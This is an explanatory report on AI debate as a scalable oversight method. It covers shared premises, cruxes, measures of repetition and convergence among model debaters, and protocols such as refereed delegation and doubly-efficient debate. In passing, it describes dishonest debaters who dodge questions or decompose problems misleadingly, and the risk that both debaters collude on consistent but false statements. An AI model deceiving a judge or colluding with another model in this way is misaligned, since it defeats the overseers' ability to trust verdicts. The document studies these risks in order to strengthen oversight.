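# Structured disagreement in AI debate: can opposing debaters share premises and part at identifiable points?

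## What AI debate is and what counts as structured disagreement

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems defend opposing answers before a less knowledgeable or less capable judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and developers can use the verdict as a reward to train the debaters. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work is too long or too hard for people to check directly.

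Two debaters can each present a complete case and leave the judge to weigh one against the other. In a structured disagreement, they accept most of the same argument and differ at a point that someone can name and check.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the debate game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses (u₂ = −u₁ in the notation of *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, 2019). The model trains by self-play, playing against copies of itself and learning from the results, as the Go program AlphaZero did. Once trained, it can answer questions without a debate.

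Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. They don't compare other features of the two places, such as the beaches. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Long arguments are long mostly because they branch, and two strong opponents need to follow only one branch. The idea of a single point of disagreement was there from the start. OpenAI's public announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), described debaters moving to simpler and simpler factual disputes until they reach one that the judge can decide directly.

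AI debate depends on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. A liar has to defend every part of a false case, while the opponent needs to refute only one part. In competitive debating between people, a speaker is penalized for every point left unanswered, and Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would find it unnatural to let one refuted point decide a debate. They also noted that this rule works less well when an argument pools several weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one piece proves little. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point and lose only for overstating it.

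An analogy with complexity theory supports the hope, but only experiments can show whether it holds for real judges. Within months, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether it holds beyond easily checked facts, and whether people can judge well when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Experiments since then have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes gains in some settings and none in others.

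The only experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels, and with random pixels it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. An honest player and a liar then took turns choosing the pixels. When the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest player won 88.9% of games. When the liar could leave the digit open and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%. This is a toy experiment, and the second version is harder for the honest player by design. Still, it gives an early reason to care about commitments, because a debater who has fixed a claim in advance cannot adapt the lie to what has already been revealed.

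To find out what the opposing debater contributes, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced. A coin flip assigns a single adviser to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. The adviser gets twice the word limit, so that the judge reads as much as in a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) added double consultancy, in which two advisers argue for the two answers and the judge reads both cases side by side, but neither adviser sees what the other wrote. Because the judge gets both sides in double consultancy and in debate, any gap between their results measures what the debaters achieve by answering each other.

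Double consultancy is therefore a useful example of unstructured disagreement, because a debate in which neither side engages with the other differs from it only in having more turns.

### A disputed profit

Suppose two debaters dispute whether a firm made a profit this year. Both accept that its costs were 97 million and that its revenue was 95 million, excluding one contract worth 5 million. They differ only on whether that contract belongs to this year or the next. The firm made 3 million if it belongs to this year and lost 2 million if it doesn't.

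Sub-claims are the smaller claims that support an answer, and decomposition is dividing a claim into them. In this example, the sub-claims concern the revenue, the costs and the date of the contract. A debater can divide a sub-claim again. For example, the contract might belong to this year only if the firm had delivered the work by December and the customer had accepted it. The debaters can then ask which of these conditions they dispute.

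The aggregation rule turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the main question. For the firm, the rule is to add up the revenue, subtract the costs, and check whether the result is above zero. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. A debater divides a claim x into sub-claims y₁ to y_q and commits to an answer z₁ to z_q for each. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a simple rule that computes an answer to x from those commitments, and the rule must give the right answer to x whenever the z's are right. One such rule is that all the sub-claims must be true. Another is a majority vote, where a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the sound published papers on the subject support it.

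A shared premise is a sub-claim on which both debaters have committed to the same answer, such as the 97 million in costs. A point of divergence is a claim on which they have committed to different answers. A crux is a point of divergence whose resolution would settle the main question, such as the contract.

Distinguishing a point of divergence from a crux matters because debaters can disagree about things that don't affect the conclusion. Suppose they also disagreed about the costs, and one debater put them at 96 million. The firm would then have made 4 million with the contract, or lost 1 million without it. The dispute over costs can't turn a profit into a loss, so a judge would waste time by examining it. Whether a disagreement is a crux also depends on the aggregation rule. If 66 of 99 papers support an assumption, a dispute over one paper can't change the majority, but if only 50 support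 it, rejecting any one of those could. An argument has high sensitivity if a few wrong sub-claims can overturn it.

Other writers use "crux" a little differently. On LessWrong's *double crux* page, which describes a technique for resolving disagreements between people, a crux is whatever would change your mind. For example, two people disagree about swimming in a lake because one believes there are crocodiles in it, and either would change their mind if persuaded about the crocodiles. In a zero-sum debate nobody has to concede, so the test has to be whether the point would settle the question for the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a disputed premise, inference step or subquestion as a crux. This broader definition is useful because two people can accept every figure in the accounts and still disagree about how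 to combine them. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses a prompt in which a crux is written as a neutral question with two premises that directly contradict each other. "Does the contract belong to this year?" fits this format, with yes and no as the premises.

### Three things called duplication

When people complain that AI debaters duplicate arguments, they can mean at least three things. These have different remedies, so it helps to name each one.

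*Repetition* is one side making the same point again in later turns. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019, with people standing in for the AI systems. The debates were on physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The dishonest debater often dodged questions or pretended not to understand them, and in many debates both sides kept rewording their best point instead of narrowing down what they disagreed about. But a later turn can resemble an earlier one and still be useful. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, measures this resemblance and warns that it may come from a rebuttal or a refinement. For example, a debater who says again that the contract belongs to this year, and now produces the delivery note, has added evidence.

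*Parallel cases* are two complete arguments for opposite answers, built from the same material. Arnesen and colleagues give a good example from a debate between two copies of a trained model about why a family in a short story is travelling. One debater says they are missionaries out to colonise planets, and quotes Reba on building a community and having babies. The other says they are after money, and quotes Grampa on a hundred million dollars. Each accuses the other of misinterpreting the quotation, in almost identical words, and adds that the story mentions no motive like the one the other proposes. The judge can't read the story. Both quotations are genuine, so the debaters could have accepted both and argued about whether either remark gives the reason for the trip, but neither debater does so.

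*Convergence* means that different models produce the same arguments without being asked to. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five models with essays by human contributors on 195 debate questions from the New York Times. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the humans' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. These results suggest that two debaters will often use the same material without being prompted to. However, the models wrote separate essays and could choose their own positions, so the figures don't show what debaters assigned to opposing sides would do.

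Banning debaters from restating their own points would reduce repetition but wouldn't stop the two sides from making parallel cases. Penalizing any overlap between the sides would be worse, because it would also penalize shared premises.

### Why shared premises help

Here is the firm's year as two full rival accounts, and as one account with one contested entry.

| | Rival account: profit | Rival account: loss | One shared account |
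|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue without the contract | 95 million | 95 million | 95 million, agreed |
| The 5 million contract | counts this year | counts next year | contested |
| Costs | 97 million | 97 million | 97 million, agreed |
| Result | profit of 3 million | loss of 2 million | profit of 3 million if it counts, loss of 2 million if not |
| What the judge must check | 3 entries and 1 sum | 3 entries and 1 sum | 1 entry and 2 sums |

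The judge has to check six entries and two sums in the rival accounts, but only one entry and two sums in the shared account. This gap grows with the number of entries. If the debaters agree on n entries and dispute k, the judge has 2(n + k) entries to check in two full accounts and k in the shared account. With a hundred agreed entries and one disputed contract, the judge would check 202 entries in the full accounts and one in the shared account.

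A careful judge could compare the two rival accounts and cross out the lines that match, but this leaves the judge doing the debaters' work, and cases written in prose rarely match line by line. For example, one debater may cite turnover of 100 million and the other sales of 95 million. They seem to disagree about revenue in general, and the judge has to discover that the whole difference comes from one contract.

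Shared premises can even help a judge who doesn't understand them. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a huge proof in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They dispute only whether the free functor is unique. Somebody who could not define any of these words can see that it follows. (They expected this to make readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that looks logical and isn't.)

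A shared premise may be false. If the costs were really 101 million, the firm lost money whichever year the contract belongs to, and a judge who rules correctly on the contract may still announce a profit. The zero-sum verdict gives some protection, because whenever an error in the agreed part would make the wrong side win, the other side has a reason to object to it. The debater arguing for a loss would have won by pointing out the missing 4 million. That protection fails if the debater doesn't know about the error. Convergence is a worry here because two debaters built from the same model are likely to have the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two accountants from rival firms.

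The judge also has to accept the premises the debaters share. Irving and colleagues point out that a good argument may depend on premises that both debaters hold and the human does not. The agreed rule for combining the entries has to be right too. Barnes and colleagues often saw dishonest debaters break a problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were individually true. Bookkeeping is an easy case because the items simply add up. Irving and colleagues say that letting one side state a summary and the other challenge any item works perfectly in such cases, but they did not know whether it would work in general.

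### The question in three parts

Debate instructions don't usually require debaters to share premises and identify where they disagree. The debate prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns each debater a statement, makes winning the primary objective, and forbids conceding or abandoning the statement at any point. Read literally, it would still allow a debater to accept an opponent's sub-claim. The "loss" debater could grant the 97 million in costs and still argue that there was a loss. But the prompt includes no instruction to look for common ground or mark where it ends.

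If the judge only declares a winner, a debater gets no direct reward for accepting a true point, and the judge may take the concession as weakness. Rewarding both debaters for agreeing could lead them to collude. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides for honesty but decided against it because, without an independent definition of honesty, the two could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

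Jiang and colleagues argue that isolating the crux lightens the judge's task, and the count above supports them on the amount of work. But less work does not guarantee a better verdict. The remaining point may be the hardest in the dispute. Once everything else is agreed, a mistake about the contract turns a loss of 2 million into a profit of 3 million, and nothing else in the debate would reveal the mistake.

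## Measuring whether debaters share premises or duplicate arguments

In the dispute over the firm's profit, a reader can easily see that the answer depends on one contract. A debate of thousands of words needs some method of counting, such as listing the distinct sub-claims in the transcript, matching different wordings of the same sub-claim, and marking each one as accepted, disputed or unanswered. A reader can then measure how much each side repeats itself, what share of the sub-claims both sides accept, and how many levels below the main question they first diverge. This scheme is only illustrative and isn't an established test.

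### Counting the profit debate

Suppose the debate has four turns. The profit side opens with the revenue, the costs and the value of the contract, and says the contract belongs to this year because the firm delivered the work by December. The loss side accepts all of this except the year. It says the contract belongs to next year because the customer hadn't signed off the work by December. The profit side replies that the customer had signed it off, and adds that the bank has just raised the firm's credit limit. The loss side ends by repeating that the contract belongs to next year.

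| Sub-claim | Level | Profit side | Loss side | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue without the contract was 95 million | 1 | yes | yes | accepted |
| Costs were 97 million | 1 | yes | yes | accepted |
| The contract was worth 5 million | 1 | yes | yes | accepted |
| The bank raised the firm's credit limit | 1 | yes | no reply | unanswered |
| The contract belongs to this year | 1 | yes | no | disputed |
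| The firm delivered the work by December | 2 | yes | yes | accepted |
| The customer signed off the work by December | 2 | yes | no | disputed |

Both sides accept four of the seven sub-claims, or 57%. Each side makes seven statements about them. Only the loss side's last statement repeats an earlier one without adding support, so the repetition rate is 0% for the profit side and 14% for the loss side. The two sides first disagree at level 1, on the year of the contract, and they trace that disagreement to the customer's sign-off at level 2, which the judge should check.

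These figures depend on how finely the researcher divides the claims. If the profit side had split the costs into wages, rent and materials, and the loss side had accepted all three, the accepted share would rise to six out of nine, or 67%, without bringing the judge any closer to a decision.

### Listing claims and matching their wordings

*Towards Effective Rebuttal* (2019) describes an attempt to identify which claims from a large collection of texts appeared in speeches by expert debaters. Most of the claims in the speeches were implicit, and debaters often seemed to spread one idea over several sentences.

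Language models can now extract the arguments from a debate turn fairly well, at least when the turns are short. In Lai's experiment, each turn was four or five sentences long, and a model extracted up to four arguments from it. Annotators who checked a sample found that the model had captured all the major arguments in 98.8% of the English turns and 95.9% of the Chinese ones.

Matching points between the two sides is harder. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) matched single words in 108 public debates between teams of experts. A word counted as a discussion point if one side introduced it during the discussion and the other side used it at least twice. Annotators examined 50 of these points and rejected 13, often because the same word referred to different ideas in different places.

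Kim and colleagues had a model compare whole arguments and choose one of four labels, from equivalent to different. Two people labelled 100 pairs using the same scale. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.61 on the four labels and 0.80 on whether the two arguments overlapped substantially. The model agreed with each person on 93% of these simpler judgments, but on only 69% and 63% of the four-way labels. Judging whether two arguments overlap substantially therefore seems more reliable than grading how similar they are.

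Researchers also have to decide how strict a match should be, and *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* sets out three levels. At the strictest level, two points of disagreement match only if they raise the same question. At the middle level, they match if settling one would settle the other, so the question of which month the contract belongs in would match the question of which year. At the broadest level, they match if settling either would end the same disagreement. The year of the contract and the customer's sign-off would then match, and the two disputed rows in the table would become one. The order of the answers doesn't affect the match, so "this year" from one side and "next year" from the other can still count as one question.

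Even with a good matcher, an overlap figure can mislead, because many points match nothing, which keeps the overlap between any two lists low. The researchers compared the cruxes a model predicted in advance with the questions on which its forecasts turned out to disagree. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, they kept the groups of matching points fixed, assigned the points to the two lists at random, and measured the overlap again. For 59 basketball games, the actual overlap was 13.4% and the shuffled overlap was 39.2%. For 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. An overlap of about 39% would therefore be at chance level for the basketball games but far below it for the Metaculus events. Anyone who finds that two debaters share 40% of their claims needs a shuffled figure for comparison. The matcher also needs more checking, because the researchers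 chose its instructions by how well it agreed with another language model, and people might judge matches differently.

### Accepted, disputed or unanswered

In the profit debate, the loss side never replied to the point about the bank. In competitive debating, this can count against it. The judge prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tells a model to note every dropped argument (a claim that got no response) and consider whether it weakens the side that dropped it. But the loss side may have thought the credit limit irrelevant, or run out of words. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which describes a formal language for scientific claims, states that "Declining to attack is not asserting agreement." Unanswered claims should be marked separately, because counting them as accepted would make the share of accepted premises too high.

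In the same work, two findings conflict only if they concern the same comparison in the same setting. If the settings differ, the system records an open question about the missing measurement instead of a conflict. By this rule, revenue figures of 100 million with the contract and 95 million without it don't conflict.

Labelling whole replies is also risky. *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) sorts guests' replies to television hosts into agreement, disagreement and neutral. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 on these labels, but the automatic classifier often chose neutral when a reply contained both support and opposition. In an AI debate, that label would hide which claims the debaters share and which they dispute. The loss side's first turn, for example, accepts four sub-claims and denies two, so each claim needs its own label.

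Human debaters usually take up an opponent's point to attack it. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues checked, opponents challenged 26 of the discussion points and supported 7. Winning teams took up more of their opponents' points than losing teams did. Teams won by moving more of the audience's votes, so this difference is evidence about persuasion but not about which side was right.

### Finding clash points automatically

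Even with a full table of claims, the reader must still find the main disagreement. *Conch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to find it in competitive debates between people. It defines a clash point as the fundamental disagreement from which the other disagreements derive.

GPT-4 first divides the transcript into blocks, which are brief arguments with their reasoning and evidence. OpenAI's o1 model then reads the whole debate and identifies the clash points, the disagreements under each one, and each side's position. It assigns these to the blocks where they come up and links related blocks into a path, so that a coach can follow one disagreement through the debate.

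Three experts, each with over five years of debate experience, checked the results. Precision is the share of the models' labels that were correct, and Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Task | Precision | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the transcript into blocks | 93.2% | 0.89 |
| Assigning clash points and disagreements to blocks | 92.7% | 0.95 |
| Identifying debating strategies | 95.2% | 0.95 |

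These figures are good, but the experts worked on only three debates, one in Chinese and two in English, totaling about 34,000 words. Precision doesn't count what a model missed, although the experts found essentially no omissions among the paths. The 92.7% is for locating the clash points in the text, not for choosing the right ones.

The output of *Conch* is too coarse for a structured debate. Each clash point is a phrase of two to four words, such as "Decision-Making Approach", and someone would still have to turn that topic into a question that the two sides answer differently. The system can, however, show when the sides are not responding to each other. A coach who used it on a debate about whether housing is a guaranteed right noticed that most of the links joined blocks from the same side. The two teams had interpreted the motion differently, so they seldom clashed directly.

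### How much models repeat in debate

Lai measured repetition in debates between language models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated 71 motions from the world universities championship in six languages, for a total of 426 debates. Each debate had two models per side and eight turns, from opening statements through rebuttals and cross-examination to closing speeches.

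The measure starts by turning each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the argument with every argument from earlier turns, by either side, and keeps only the closest match:

r(a) = the highest similarity between a and any earlier argument

The score for a turn is the average of r over its arguments. The average score was 0.662 for English debates, 0.708 for Chinese, and between 0.637 and 0.652 for the other four languages. These numbers are similarities, so 0.662 doesn't mean that models repeated two thirds of their arguments.

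To estimate how often arguments were repeated, Lai had human annotators compare each argument in a sample with its closest earlier match. After weighting the sample to represent all the debates, Lai estimated that 21.1% of English arguments and 17.4% of Chinese ones substantively repeated an earlier argument. Including partial repetitions and extensions raised both figures to about 55%. The automatic score was a poor guide to individual cases, since its correlation with the human labels was only 0.195.

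High similarity scores often came from useful replies. Lai had a model classify 200 pairs from the most similar tenth, and it labelled 28.5% as redundant restatement, 35% as rebuttal and 36.5% as refinement or extension. Redundant restatements made up 40% of the English pairs but only 17% of the Chinese ones, even though Chinese debates had higher similarity scores. This is a reason to be cautious about ranking debates by average similarity. The embedding may explain much of the gap in scores between the languages, because it shrank from 0.047 to 0.009 when Lai translated Chinese debates into English and scored them again.

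Lai also tried to reduce repetition with instructions, using ten of the motions in English and Chinese. Under a "strong-novelty" instruction, each speaker had to review the whole debate silently, restate nothing from it even in different words, and add at least one new argument, example, causal mechanism, effect on some group, or tradeoff. Average similarity, which was around 0.7, fell only slightly, by 0.029 in English and 0.027 in Chinese.

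A "targeted-clash" instruction is closer to what structured debate requires. Each speaker had to identify the most important unresolved disagreement between the sides and advance the debate on that point, with at least one reason or example that nobody had raised. This instruction also lowered similarity in both languages on Lai's main embedding model, but the requirement for new material could alone explain the drop. The test didn't show whether speakers found the right disagreement or accepted any of the other side's points before reaching it.

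### How much models converge

Kim and colleagues measured convergence instead. Their unique rate is the share of arguments in a group that match no other argument in that group. A larger group offers more chances of a match, so they compared groups at the same sample size. For an argument with d matches in a group of n, the chance that a sample of m arguments containing it includes none of its matches is

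C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The unique rate is the average of this over the group. Suppose nine people write about a question and one of their arguments has a single match. In samples of five, that argument counts as C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, or half unique. If five models all give the same main argument, each of their arguments counts as zero.

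This rate was 65.3% for people and 3.4% for models in the New York Times debates. In longer essays from 61 *Boston Review* forums, where the median human essay was 1,150 words, the rate was 78.6% for people and 18.4% for models. These were also separate essays, so the results show convergence between models, not duplication between opponents.

In one part of the study, Kim and colleagues assigned positions by giving five models the same person's main argument, background and tone. Only 6.8% of the resulting supporting points were unique, but all five models were defending the same position.

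Six of the automatic evaluators in the study compared essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays with essays whose main argument was unique. They favored the common arguments in roughly 59% to 75% of debates, depending on the evaluator and on whether people or models had written the essays. A model that grades debate transcripts for quality might therefore mark down an unusual argument even when it is sound.

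### Why one number isn't enough

Here is the profit debate again, beside two invented alternatives. In the first, the recital, each side states the revenue, the costs and the value of the contract, then repeats them all, and neither mentions the year. In the second, the novelty debate, each turn adds three new points, such as a new office or a fall in the share price, and nobody answers any of them.

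| | Profit debate | Recital | Novelty debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sub-claims | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Statements that only repeat | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Sub-claims both sides address | 86% | 100% | 0% |
| Sub-claims both sides accept | 57% | 100% | 0% |
| First divergence below the main question | level 1 | none | none |

The novelty debate has the best score on repetition and the recital has the best score on accepted premises, but neither gives the judge anything to decide.

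Experiments with models give some reason to worry that a debater who must say something new each turn could easily stray from the disputed point. When Kim and colleagues asked models for varied essays, the unique rate for main arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. But only 47.6% to 60.3% of those arguments overlapped with anything a human contributor to the same debate had said. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, one new argument was that sterilization gets in the way of authentic human connection. An argument that no contributor made isn't necessarily bad, since a handful of writers can't cover everything.

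Lai's results on quality are also mixed. When another model scored the debates out of ten, those with higher similarity tended to score lower. A milder instruction to add new material lowered similarity by almost the same amount in English and Chinese. But less repetition doesn't guarantee that the debaters answer each other, since the score for engaging with the other side rose by 0.70 in English but by only 0.10 in Chinese, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

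High overlap is just as ambiguous. In one English debate, a speaker said that the quality of art can be "assessed" objectively, and a teammate later said that it can be "evaluated" objectively. The two claims had a similarity of 0.997, and the second simply repeats the first. In an Arabic debate, speakers on opposite sides both said that international trust and legal expertise are no reason to exclude the poor. Their claims had a similarity of 0.953 and could be a shared premise worth recording. The score can't distinguish repetition from a shared premise, but a record of who made each claim at least shows which similar claims come from opposite sides.

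Even the full set of marks doesn't show whether a disputed claim is a crux. The table would mark the costs, 96 or 97 million, as disputed at level 1, just like the year of the contract, even though the dispute over costs is harmless. To tell them apart, someone has to change each answer in turn and redo the sum.

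## Dividing one claim so that opposing answers must part somewhere

The counts in the last section describe a debate that has already taken place. A designer can also set up a debate in advance so that the two sides must disagree on at least one sub-claim.

### The divergence argument

Suppose both debaters accept that the answer to a claim x follows from the answers to sub-claims y₁ to y_q by a fixed rule f. One debater commits to the answers z₁ to z_q and the other to z′₁ to z′_q. They reach opposite conclusions about x, so

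f(z₁, …, z_q) ≠ f(z′₁, …, z′_q)

A fixed rule always gives the same output for the same inputs. If two debaters apply the same rule to their sub-claim answers and reach opposing conclusions, they must have answered at least one sub-claim differently.

That sub-claim now has two opposing answers, so the debaters can divide it and compare answers again. They stop when they reach a claim that the judge can check directly. If each division produces ten sub-claims, six divisions are enough to single out one claim among a million. In the profit debate, the first division led from the profit to the year of the contract, and the second led to the customer's sign-off.

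The debaters give different answers to the last claim, so at least one of them is wrong about it. If one debater has answered everything correctly, that debater wins. If both have made mistakes, the judge may catch only one debater's mistake, and the winner's main answer may still be false.

The argument guarantees a point of divergence, but not a crux. We can look for a crux by starting with one side's answers and replacing them one at a time with the other side's. The conclusion must change at some point. If the two sides in the profit debate also dispute the costs, the conclusion changes when the answer about the contract is replaced, whichever answer is replaced first.

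Replacing one side's answers with the other's, one at a time, doesn't always single out one claim. Suppose one side says 60 of 99 papers support an assumption, the other says only 40 do, and they disagree about 20 papers. The majority flips at the eleventh replacement, whichever paper that is. No single paper is a crux, so a judge can't settle the question by examining only one.

### When each side brings its own decomposition

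The argument fails if the debaters divide the claim differently. Suppose the profit side says the firm earned 100 million, including the contract, and spent 97 million. The loss side ignores this and looks at the bank account, which held 10 million at the start of the year and 8 million at the end. The firm took out no loans and paid nothing to its owners, so the loss side concludes that the firm lost 2 million.

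Both sides can accept all of these figures, which are consistent because the customer hasn't paid the 5 million yet. The debaters reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing on any sub-claim, because their lists contain different sub-claims and they use different rules to combine them. This is how parallel cases arise. Asking the debaters to divide their claims further won't help, since each would produce a more detailed version of its own case.

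The debaters actually disagree about the decomposition, specifically whether a fall in the bank balance means that the firm made a loss. Once someone writes this down as a claim, they have a point of divergence again and can ask whether the accounting rules count income when the firm earns it or when the customer pays. Accounting has rules for this, but many subjects don't. For example, two people who disagree about whether a hospital is good may accept all the figures on waiting times and survival rates but have no agreed rule for weighing one against the other.

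A protocol can avoid the problem by letting only one debater divide the claim while the other chooses which part to attack, or by dividing the claim with a procedure that both sides have already accepted. The mathematical results on debate each use one of these methods.

### The tree of arguments and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues describe all the possible debates about a question as a tree, with a branch for every reply. Fully justifying the right answer would take the whole tree, which may be far too large for anyone to read. A single debate follows one path through it. With strong debaters, this path is evidence about the rest of the tree, because a losing debater who had a better reply would have used it. Similarly, an amateur who can count the score in Go can tell which of two professionals won without understanding most of the moves.

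Debaters can divide a long chain of reasoning into branches even if it seems to have none. One debater states what the chain has established by the halfway point, and the other chooses which half to dispute. If they keep halving the disputed part, ten choices are enough to reduce a chain of 1,000 steps to a single step.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version of that example, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, but there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

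1. Alice has to divide her count, and says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure.
2. She says there are two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the first figure.
3. She says there is one in the pair 8 and 9, and one in the pair 10 and 11. Bob disputes the first pair.
4. She says that 9 is the prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 times 3, and Bob wins.

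Alice could have put the extra prime in a different part of the range, but Bob would then have disputed that part. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether one number is prime. Narrowing the range from all the numbers below 2ⁿ to a single number takes n halvings.

To see how far the method could go in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can answer only fairly easy questions. With one debater to supply a proof, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two opposing debaters, the right verdict on a question q depends on whether Alice has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, that ends with H accepting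 her answer:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be written as a game in which two players alternate for a polynomial number of turns.

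The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is false, and the best method of counting primes that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n binary digits, or about 10³⁰ steps when n is 200. No real debater could do that much work, though the judge's task would be easy. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies only, and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem does show that a judge's weakness doesn't by itself rule out supervising much stronger debaters.

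### Refereed delegation of computation

A similar method exists for checking ordinary computer programs, and it requires much less of the honest side. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak verifier with competing provers to work by Feige and others from the late 1980s. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, used it for a client who pays others to run a long program and lacks the computing power to rerun it. The client gives the job to several servers. If their outputs differ, a referee, who can be the client, identifies the wrong one. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The researchers built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on cloud servers.

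*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that two servers that start with the same program and input but finish with different outputs must part at some step, where they begin in the same state and end in different ones. The state is everything the program needs in order to continue, such as the contents of the computer's memory. States may be huge, so for each one the servers send only a hash, a short code computed from the state. Nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash, so a server that has sent one can't change its account of the state later.

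Suppose the program has 1,048,576 steps and one server makes an error at step 700,000. The referee asks both servers for the hash of the state halfway through. The servers diverged in the second half if the hashes match, and in the first half if they differ. The referee then asks about the middle of that half, and so on.

| Round | Steps completed | Do the hashes match? | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
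| 1 | 524,288 | yes | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | no | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | yes | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | no | 65,536 |
| 5 | 688,128 | yes | 32,768 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | yes | 1 |

Each round halves the search, and 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, so 20 rounds are enough to find that the servers agree after step 699,999 and differ after step 700,000. The referee gets the earlier state from one of them, checks it against the agreed hash, runs step 700,000, and sees which server's next hash is right.

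(A dishonest server could send hashes that differ from the honest ones, match them again for a while, and then differ once more. The search might then miss the first divergence and find a later one. This doesn't matter, because at any step where the servers start from the same state and end in different ones, at least one of them is wrong.)

A dispute can take fewer rounds if the referee reads more in each. *BitVMX* (2024), which describes a system for checking computations on Bitcoin, divides the disputed stretch into n parts instead of two, so l rounds can cover nˡ steps. Since 1,048,576 is also 32⁴, four rounds would be enough, with 31 new hashes in each. Similarly, a debater who divides a claim into many sub-claims shortens the debate but gives the opponent and the judge more to read at every level.

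Arun and colleagues apply the method to training neural networks. Their referee finds the training step where two servers' results diverge, then the single operation within that step that causes the difference, such as one matrix multiplication. Checking this operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

### Doubly-efficient debate

A program can contain steps that only a person can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. A person must judge whether a flaw is clear.

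In one protocol, debater A carries out a plan and writes down every step. Where the plan calls for human judgment, A predicts what people would say. Debater B looks for a mistake and points to one step. The judge checks only that step. A wins if it is correct, and B wins if it is not.

"Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater can do their work in a reasonable time. If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to complete it and win the debate, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This is the main advance on the 2018 result, which required the honest debater to have unlimited computing power too.

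When everyone would give the same answer to a question of judgment, the judge needs to consult people at most once per debate, however long the task is. When people would differ, A has to predict how many would agree. For example, A might leave out a study and predict that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and A wins if the share who see one is close enough to three quarters.

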